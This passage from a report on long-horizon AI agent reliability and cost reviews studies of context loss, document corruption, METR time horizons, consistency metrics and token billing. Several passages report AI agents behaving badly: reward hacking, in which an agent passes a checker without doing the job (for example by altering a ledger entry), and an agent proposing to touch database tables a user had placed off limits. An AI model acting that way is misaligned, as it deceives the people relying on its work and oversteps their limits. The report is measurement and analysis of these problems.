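More storage does not help if the scaffold keeps the wrong results. In another test, the store had room for all 16 results that later steps might need. Accuracy was 93% when the scaffold kept those 16, but 41% when it discarded whichever result the agent had used least recently. Compaction can likewise discard information that an office agent needs later.

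Information can also get lost while it is still in the context. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a task much like the invoice job. The model read 400 ledger records one at a time. For each, it had to write the number of records so far and the sum of two amounts, or flag the record if its code had appeared before. In 20 runs on one machine, it wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new records in the first half of each run and 39 of 3,740 in the second half, counted across all runs. It missed about 5% of repeats that came 5 or 40 records after the original, but 25% of those that came 150 records after it.

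The running count, by contrast, was right on all 8,000 lines. Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record, and the count went wrong in every run, while the sums showed no clear change. In another test, Serval raised the count by ten once. The count was still ten too high about 20 records later in all 20 runs, but a reminder of the correct count before each record corrected it within two steps. The model kept counting from one wrong figure in its history, which differs from self-conditioning, where new errors become more frequent.

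Accuracy also depends on whether a model can see its own earlier reasoning. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the previous ones. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. On one provider's servers, it got the exact answer in 21 of the 34 runs it completed, which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs gave no answer, although some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped. Most errors in the failed runs came from carrying the numbers forward incorrectly.

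In the MD5 task, the success rate collapsed when the scaffold removed the model's reasoning from previous turns, though deleting old reasoning may have helped in the running-sum experiment. The results probably differ because each visible reply in the running sum already contained the current total, whereas the model in the MD5 task kept track of its four numbers in its reasoning.

A short, accurate summary of the current state can replace a long history. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, fell from 61% in the first five turns of a dialogue to 9% after turn 20. When the model received a verified summary instead of the full dialogue, its accuracy averaged 65% from turn 21 to turn 100. An office agent would usually have to write its own summary, which nobody would have verified.

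### Twenty edits to one document

The experiments above used artificial records and sums. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They had no correct answers to compare the results with, so they chose edits that a second instruction could undo. In one case, the model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one ledger in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the merged ledger would match the original.

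The researchers chained ten of these round trips together, for a total of 20 edits. After each round trip, a program broke the document into its parts and scored how well they matched the original. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe lowered the score considerably, but changing 200 g to 0.2 kg did not lower it. The table shows the average percentage of the score that six of the 19 models lost.

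| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 13.4 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 20.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 25.1 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4 | 81.2 | 85.3 |

Each edit ran in a new session, so the model saw the document but not its earlier replies. The damage therefore accumulated in the file. Starting a new conversation can prevent self-conditioning, but it would not repair the file.

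A few large failures, round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points, accounted for about 80% of the loss. GPT-5.4 had such a failure in the first round trip in 14% of runs, and 55% of runs had at least one by the tenth. If the risk had been 14% in every round trip, the second figure would have been 78%, so some documents and edits were probably much riskier than others. A user who checked the first few results could easily conclude that the agent was safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to spot.

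Losses were greater with longer documents. Over 20 edits, GPT-5.4 lost about 9% with 1,000-token documents and 40% with 10,000-token ones. Removing unrelated files from the context cut its average loss from 28.5% to 22.2%. Giving it tools to run code and write files raised the average slightly, from 28.5% to 31.7%, although the researchers used only a basic scaffold. The models preserved computer code far better than other kinds of document. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python files almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

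The paper attracted enough attention that Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between edits, and says the benchmark did not measure whether models completed tasks or satisfied users. It also warns against treating the simple scaffold used in the tests as representative of commercial products, which can add checks and specialised tools. These are fair limits on the result, but the note gives no figures for how much such checks reduce the damage. The experiment is quite close to the situation of a firm that lets an agent edit the same ledger week after week without checking it.

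### Longer tasks on websites, databases and robots

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened existing agent tasks in two ways. They inserted extra steps that the agent could not skip, such as permission checks in an operating system or additional filters in a database query. For websites and simulated robots, they joined several separate tasks into one. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions did not count.

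The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply in all four settings, though the drop came much earlier on websites than in databases. Part of the decline occurs because each added step is another chance to fail, and the inserted steps may also be harder than the original ones.

The study then sorted the failures into seven kinds. Four occur in short and long runs alike:

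- missing a change in the environment, such as a page that has not loaded
- misunderstanding the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly, either in dividing up the task or in choosing the next action.

The other three occur mainly in long runs. An agent may overlook an instruction that is still in its context, lose information as it drops out of the context, or build on an earlier mistake. In one example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index from one of them.

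A language model did most of the sorting. On a sample of 40 failed runs, it agreed well with a human expert, and rather better than two experts agreed with each other. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that poor planning of sub-tasks and forgotten instructions become the dominant causes of failure as tasks get longer. Their main breakdown pools tasks of all lengths within each setting, so it is good evidence that these failures are common but weaker evidence that their share grows with task length.

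*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested planning more directly, using decisions partway through long tasks. Models chose worse when the consequences would appear only much later. More thinking did not help. Raising the thinking setting from lowest to highest changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for the related GPT-5.6 Luna. The models thought longest about the hardest decisions, but the information needed to settle them emerged only later in the task.

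### Four causes of failure

The failures in these experiments have four main causes, which can occur together in a single run.

| Cause | Example in the invoice job | What has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Slips in execution | The agent misreads an amount | Large gains from bigger models and thinking |
| Poor plans | It matches payments by amount alone, although several suppliers charge the same | Little gain from more thinking |
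| Lost information | It fails to recognise an invoice that it saw 25 steps earlier | Larger models use long histories better, but cannot use what the scaffold has deleted |
| Contamination by earlier errors | It carries a wrong total into the final report | Thinking greatly reduces self-conditioning, but wrong figures can still persist |

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested models on writing programs that simulate events in a 3D scene. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both running in the Claude Code scaffold, scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped less in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so the software around the model accounts for some of the decline. Longer scenes may also be harder at every stage, so this is weaker evidence about causes than the planted-error test.

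Contamination also seems hard to remove in full agent systems. Wang and colleagues found that agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs described earlier, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the same false belief, and the problem returned in another form.

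Deleting a model's old replies helps with only some types of task. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, found that in one type, deleting them reduced errors that the model had introduced itself. In another, the replies helped the model follow minor instructions that it might otherwise have missed.

Artificial tasks can show that a cause exists, but they give little idea of how often it affects office work. They are harder than real work in some ways. An agent processing real invoices can add up amounts in a spreadsheet, reopen a file to recover details it has lost and compare its total with the bank statement, none of which the running-sum test allowed. The tasks are also easier in some ways, because each step is obvious and the instructions are clear. Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. However, they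 also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including online shopping and research questions.

Records of real work suggest caution about blaming failures on lost information. Mehrotra and colleagues examined 3,592 runs by software agents and found that agents failed more often on tasks that required them to retain more information. After controlling for task difficulty and run length, the link was no longer statistically significant. However, agents in failed runs were less likely to return to relevant files they had read long before. In the manufacturer's job, the ledger and the invoices stay in the folder throughout, so an agent that forgets an amount can look it up again if it realises it needs to.

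## Benchmark evidence on task length and repeatability

METR has the longest record of how agents perform on tasks of different lengths. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because ordinary benchmark scores give little idea of what a model could do at work, whereas most people can picture what a skilled person gets done in two hours.

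### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR treats it as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.

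The agent then makes six runs at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the outcomes, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, P(t) is the predicted success rate, T is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P(t) is one half), and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% success rate, (t/T)^b has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is T × (1/4)^(1/b). The more steeply success falls, the closer the two horizons are.

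METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If the checker wrongly rejected every answer to one task in a hundred, a perfect agent would score only 99%.

### Horizons of minutes, then hours

The table gives 50% horizons for six models. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of the test. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026).

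| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

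In METR's data, Opus 4.6 has an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, has time horizons of about 17 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%.

METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and revised 53 of the old ones, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Together, such changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

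Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure in March 2026 after correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in METR's human task times affect the time horizons more than their growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. But if the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving a range of 5 to 28 hours for Opus 4.6. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people,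 a possibility that remains untested.

A different set of tasks gives much longer horizons but similar growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea to a separate machine-learning benchmark and found a doubling time of 4.8 months. It put GPT-5 at 14.5 hours and Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, three to four times METR's figures. A 12-hour horizon measured on METR's tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold for other work, such as bookkeeping.

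Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve. Tasks of 30 minutes were scarcely harder for models than tasks of two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was therefore relatively easy to achieve, and the growth since then is more impressive than METR's chart suggests.

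### The gap between 50% and 80%

If an agent's hazard were constant and all tasks of one length were equally hard, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. The actual ratio is about ten for Opus 4.6 and nearly six for Mythos Preview. Under those assumptions, Opus 4.6, with its 50% horizon of 12 hours, would complete tasks of almost four hours 80% of the time. Its actual 80% horizon is 70 minutes.

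The mix of easy and hard tasks described earlier explains at least part of this. GPT-5, for example, succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and failed every run on another third.

The shape of METR's curve may also exaggerate the gap. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and a little over an hour, but a curve through METR's two horizons predicts about 86% in the middle of that range. If Fithian is right that difficulty barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, a curve based on a steady change in difficulty would be too shallow, and the true 80% horizon could be longer than 70 minutes.

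Even so, the gap matters to buyers. If an agent has a reported horizon of 12 hours, a buyer who gives it a day and a half of work should expect it to fail about half the time. To get four successes in five, the buyer would have to choose tasks of about an hour, or perhaps somewhat more.

### Why the measure is running out

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which includes the 17-hour estimate for Mythos Preview. There are too few long tasks to measure such horizons reliably. The estimate of a 50% horizon depends mostly on tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, so those results are almost no help in estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

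Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. A few results can therefore shift the estimate by many hours, which is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end. METR acknowledged the need for longer tasks in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but they are expensive to make. Timing three specialists on one forty-hour task takes three weeks of working time in total, and some of the specialists may fail the task.

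Cheating is a separate problem that longer tasks won't solve. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the checker without doing the job. In the invoice job, an agent might notice that the checker compares only two totals and change a ledger entry to make them match. METR searches for such runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review the suspicious ones before it finalizes the scores.

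METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out discards much of the evidence. None of these methods is clearly correct, because a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. For someone who wants the work done, however, a cheating run is a failure, and may be worse than an honest failure because it looks like a success.

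METR published an updated version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon becomes a 40-hour one in about six months. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

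Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff did, though, rate the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks like these, where results are hard to check.

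Most of METR's tasks are tidier than office work, with clear instructions and an answer that software can check. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the quality of the whole product instead of running automatic tests.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), a critic of the trend, compared METR-style horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style horizons were extrapolated from the models' scores on a general capability index, not measured by METR, so extrapolation errors may account for some of the difference. Those errors alone would still have difficulty explaining a factor of 30 or more.

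### Short and long tasks in three kinds of work

METR's tasks are nearly all technical. *Beyond pass@1* tested a wider range of work, with 396 tasks split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. Each category had equal numbers of tasks at four lengths, measured in human time: up to five minutes, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs finished.

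The share of tasks completed in full was about a third lower for the long tasks than for the short ones. The study also gave partial credit by splitting each task into three to six parts, weighting them by importance, and adding up the weights of the parts that the agent got right.

| Kind of work | Partial credit, short tasks | Partial credit, very long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 90% | 44% |
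| Document processing | 74% | 71% |

In software, a short task meant fixing one function, while a very long one could mean converting a whole program from Python 2 to Python 3. Agents managed less than half of the very long tasks. In document processing, the category closest to the invoice job, task length made hardly any difference to performance, probably because human time is a poor guide to an agent's workload there. A person may need hours to read five long specifications that an agent can open in five steps. Even on document tasks of five minutes or less, though, agents lost a quarter of the credit.

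The study's measures don't support some of its conclusions well. Variance in success across tasks grew by a factor of at least 2.4 between short and long tasks for the strongest models, but by no more than about 1.3 for middling ones, and the study treats this growth as a mark of capability. The models' average success rates alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model either always or never solves a given task. If it solves a share m of the tasks, the variance is m × (1 − m), which is largest when m is one half. When a strong model's success rate drops from 95% on short tasks to 50% on long ones, its variance rises about fivefold. When a weaker model's rate drops from 60% to 30%, its variance falls slightly.

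The measure of "meltdown", in which an agent stops working coherently, has a similar weakness. A meltdown is recorded when the variety of tools an agent uses rises suddenly over a few steps. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19%. But this measure could count an agent that switches tools for good reasons, and it would miss one that calls the same tool over and over.

Adding memory to the scaffold did not improve long-task scores for any of the ten models, and it lowered them for some. The test covered only one simple kind of memory, so better designs may still help.

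### Five attempts at the same task

τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, introduced the pass^k score, the chance that all k attempts succeed. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at its retail tasks, but the chance of success on all eight attempts at a task was only 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that figure would have been 2%, so the model was dependable on some requests and erratic on others.

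The broadest study of this kind is Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

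Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded every instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. From the results they calculated twelve metrics, which they grouped under four properties borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

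| Property | What the metrics capture | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and consume similar resources | Little improvement, and outcomes still vary |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions | Already near the maximum for failures and formats, with modest gains on rewording |
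| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches results | Better calibration, mixed results at telling successes from failures |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | Markedly fewer violations |

An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate. For example, it gets about 80% of tasks right when it is 80% confident. Calibration has improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Confidence is useful for that only if it is higher on successes than on failures, which the researchers call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and worsened in some of the most recent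 models.

Good calibration would help the manufacturer predict how many of the year's twelve reconciliations will contain a mistake, while good discrimination would show the bookkeeper which months to check.

The drop in violations is a real improvement, although another language model judged them. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly keep safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99 times in 100 and causes a disaster once would still have an excellent average.

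The overall score averages the other three properties. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose much more. The score's gains were limited partly because two ninths of it measures resistance to tool failures and changed formats, and most models were already close to the maximum on both.

The comparison between older and newer models may also be slightly unfair to the newer ones. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so the researchers ran them with their makers' defaults, which may allow more randomness and make the results less consistent.

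### Is reliability improving?

METR describes the trends in its 50% and 80% horizons as "very similar" and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. By that account, the length of task that agents can do reliably is doubling every few months. The Princeton researchers found only small improvements in reliability over two years, but the two groups measure different things, so both can be right.

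The Princeton team designed its metrics to be independent of accuracy. If p is the share of runs at a task that succeed, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. Over five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, since the outcome was the same every time.

Suppose an agent's chance of success rises from 20% to 80% on every task. Its consistency score stays the same, because (2 × 0.2 − 1)² and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² are both 0.36. Yet its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.03% to 33%, which most customers would call a huge gain in reliability.

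METR's 80% horizon averages over tasks, so it does not distinguish an agent that always solves the same four tasks in five from one with an 80% chance on each. The first agent is far easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks not to give it. METR's horizons also leave out most of what the Princeton study covers, such as how rewording an instruction affects the agent's performance and whether the agent can detect its own failures.

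METR's finding supports the Princeton one in a way. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them and the steepness of the curve stay the same. Agents are then no more dependable near the limit of their ability than before, but they reach that limit on longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about half of METR's one-hour tasks in February 2025, and a year later Opus 4.6 succeeded on at least four fifths of them. A firm should see fewer failures with each new model on a job it repeats every month, but may see about as many as before if it responds to each model by assigning longer jobs.

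### Whether capability makes reliability measures redundant

Some critics argue that separate measures of reliability are unnecessary, an objection Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that succeeded every time would be consistent, handle any wording of a task, and have no failures to predict. These critics conclude that developers should just keep making models more capable, and that reliability will follow.

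The study's best evidence that capability and reliability are separate is that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. But a small model that fails a task five times out of five also counts as perfectly consistent, so the result doesn't prove that the two are separate.

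The objection holds in the limit, and the best agents may already be close to that limit on easy tasks, but confirming this for a particular job takes many trials. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row, and these studies made only five or six attempts per task.

Agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision. Suppose two agents each get 19 of 20 reconciliations right. One reports low confidence in the twentieth and high confidence in the rest, while the other reports the same confidence in all 20. Once the firm has learned that it can trust the first agent's confidence, the bookkeeper has to check only one of that agent's reconciliations, but still has to check all 20 of the second agent's.

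## Where the money goes in a single run

The costs of using an agent include supervision and the provider's bill. The provider charges for the whole history again at every step, so the bill grows faster than the number of steps.

### How the bill grows with the number of steps

Suppose the context holds P tokens at step 1 and each step adds a tokens. The model reads P tokens at step 1, P + a at step 2, and P + (n − 1)a at step n. Over a run of n steps, it therefore reads a total of

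nP + a × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second with its square, so the total grows quadratically. If P is 10,000 and a is 2,000, the model reads 10.9 million tokens in 100 steps and 41.8 million in 200. Doubling the steps means reading 3.8 times as many tokens, even though the context at step 200 is only 408,000 tokens long.

The table shows what such runs cost at the rates listed earlier for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, assuming that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step. The other assumption is that Anthropic charges its usual 25% extra to store new input for reuse, which raises the price of that input from $8 to $10 per million tokens.

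| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Share of the cached bill spent on rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $24.60 | $2.65 | 21% |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $89.20 | $6.22 | 34% |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $338.40 | $16.36 | 51% |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $1,316.80 | $48.64 | 67% |

Caching cuts the cost of the 200-step run by 95%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. Doubling a run from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by 2.3, and doubling it from 200 to 400 multiplies the cost by 3. From about step 97 onward, rereading the old text costs more than everything else in the step.

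Some providers also charge more per token when the context is long. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input and cache rates double and the output rate rises by half once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The run in this example passes that threshold at step 133. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the 100-step run costs $15.79 and the 200-step run costs $77.09, almost five times as much.

The invoice job is cheap because it is short. With the sizes assumed earlier, the model reads about 2.4 million tokens in forty steps, and the job costs about $2.40 at Fable 5.2's rates. Rereading accounts for only a fifth of the cost.

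### Token records from 16,000 runs

Bai and colleagues measured how many tokens agents use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, each with tests that check the solution. Eight models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each attempted every problem four times in the same scaffold.

On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on one of these problems as a chatbot used in a conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as it took to answer a single question about code. Repairing a fault in a large program is a much bigger job than explaining a function, so these ratios don't measure waste. Bai and colleagues attribute most of the gap to "exponential growth" of input tokens, but they use the term loosely. Exponential growth would multiply the total by the same factor at every step. Resending a steadily growing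 history makes the total grow quadratically, which is much slower.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also divided each run into five phases: setting up, exploring the code, fixing it, testing the fix and finishing. Cached input cost the most in every phase, even though it is the cheapest kind of token. In one 31-step run they traced in detail, the cost of rereading rose slowly and steadily. The most expensive steps were those where the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote long scripts.

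Across the four runs of the same problem, the most expensive cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take a person were only a weak guide to token use. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

Spending more on a problem did little to improve the chance of solving it. When the researchers ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. That doesn't prove the extra steps were useless, since an agent may take more steps because it has run into difficulties.

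Failures also tended to cost more than successes. Most models used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight models failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2, an open model. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents can't reliably detect when they can't solve a problem, so they keep working on it.

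These failures raise the average cost of a success. Suppose that 70% of runs succeed in 100 steps and the other 30% fail after 200. At the prices in the table, the firm pays an average of $13.23 per success, more than twice the $6.22 that a successful run costs by itself.

### Predicting the bill

Agents are poor at forecasting their own costs. Bai and colleagues asked each agent to inspect a project and estimate how many tokens a repair would need, without attempting it. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match, and the forecasts were usually too low. For Claude Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the repair itself, though for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

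A cheap trial run makes an agent's costs easier to predict. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the open model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five software problems, varying the task description and the amount of thinking, and then used the results from four problems to predict costs for the fifth. The typical error was 161% without any run of the fifth problem, but 36% after a single run costing 11 cents. With that one run, the correlation between predicted and actual costs was 0.72 among runs with the same thinking setting. A firm that repeats a job every month could probably use last month's bill in the same way.

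Even the best forecast leaves some uncertainty, because the cost of identical runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 in either direction. None of the task descriptions Smékal tried narrowed this range. At that level of variation, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found.

### When the cheaper model costs more

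A model with a lower price per token can cost more to run if it uses more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models by list price, defined as the input price plus the output price, and by actual cost. It covered eight models and nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 55 of 252 comparisons (22%), the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but its total bill was 22% higher, at $643 against $527.

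Most of these reversals came from thinking tokens. On one mathematics problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used nearly 12,000. Gemini 3 Flash's answer cost 2.5 times as much. Excluding thinking tokens from the cost reduced the number of reversals by 70%.

Those tasks involved single questions, not agents working in a loop. Chen and colleagues added agent tasks in a May 2026 revision of the paper and found reversals in 32% of comparisons. One model could take ten times as many steps as another on the same task. The revision also included a newer model, GPT-5.4, so the agent tasks may not explain the whole increase.

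The 22% figure comes from tests in which each model could reason as fully as possible, and reversals may be less common at ordinary settings. It is also based only on cost, so a more expensive model may still be better value if it gets more answers right.

In Bai and colleagues' study, however, higher spending did not always come with better results. Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 and had the lowest accuracy of the eight models. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 problems they all solved, so a buyer with problems of that kind could have chosen the most economical model without solving fewer of them. To find that model, a buyer would have to run the candidates on its own work and divide each bill by the number of jobs completed.

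### Shortening the history

Compaction prevents quadratic growth by limiting the length of the context. Suppose the scaffold in the 200-step example replaces the history with a 5,000-token summary after every 50 steps. The model then reads 12.9 million tokens instead of 41.8 million, including what it reads to write the summaries. The bill falls from $16.36 to about $11.30, a saving of 31%. If cached input cost a tenth as much as new input, as it does for many models, the saving would be more than half.

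Shortening the history saves less when runs are short. In Smékal's experiment, a typical run took 12 to 38 steps, depending on the problem. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the bill, so trimming the input could not have saved much. Smékal recommends reducing the number of steps instead, but that can also save little. If the invoice agent read the invoices five at a time, the model would read less than half as many tokens, but the cost would fall by only about 28 cents because the agent would still have to read every invoice once and write up the results.

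How often the scaffold shortens the history also affects the cost, because each change near the beginning loses the cache discount on everything after it. At Fable 5.2's rates, reprocessing a 200,000-token history costs $2, compared with 4 cents for rereading it from the cache. Trimming a little at every step can therefore cost more than it saves.

Evidence from actual runs is mixed on whether deleting a model's past reasoning saves money. *Think or Remember* (2026) tested this on five sequences of programming tasks. Under one method of managing the agent's memory, deletion cut the cost by 30.9% and the number of tasks passed rose from seven to nine. Under another, deletion raised the cost by 8% and the agent passed nine tasks either way. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning may have to generate it again, which is billed at output prices. Five sequences are too few to show whether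 deletion is safe in general.

Shortening can also remove information the agent needs later, as the controlled experiments showed. For the invoice job, saving a few cents would not justify that risk.

### Clearer task descriptions

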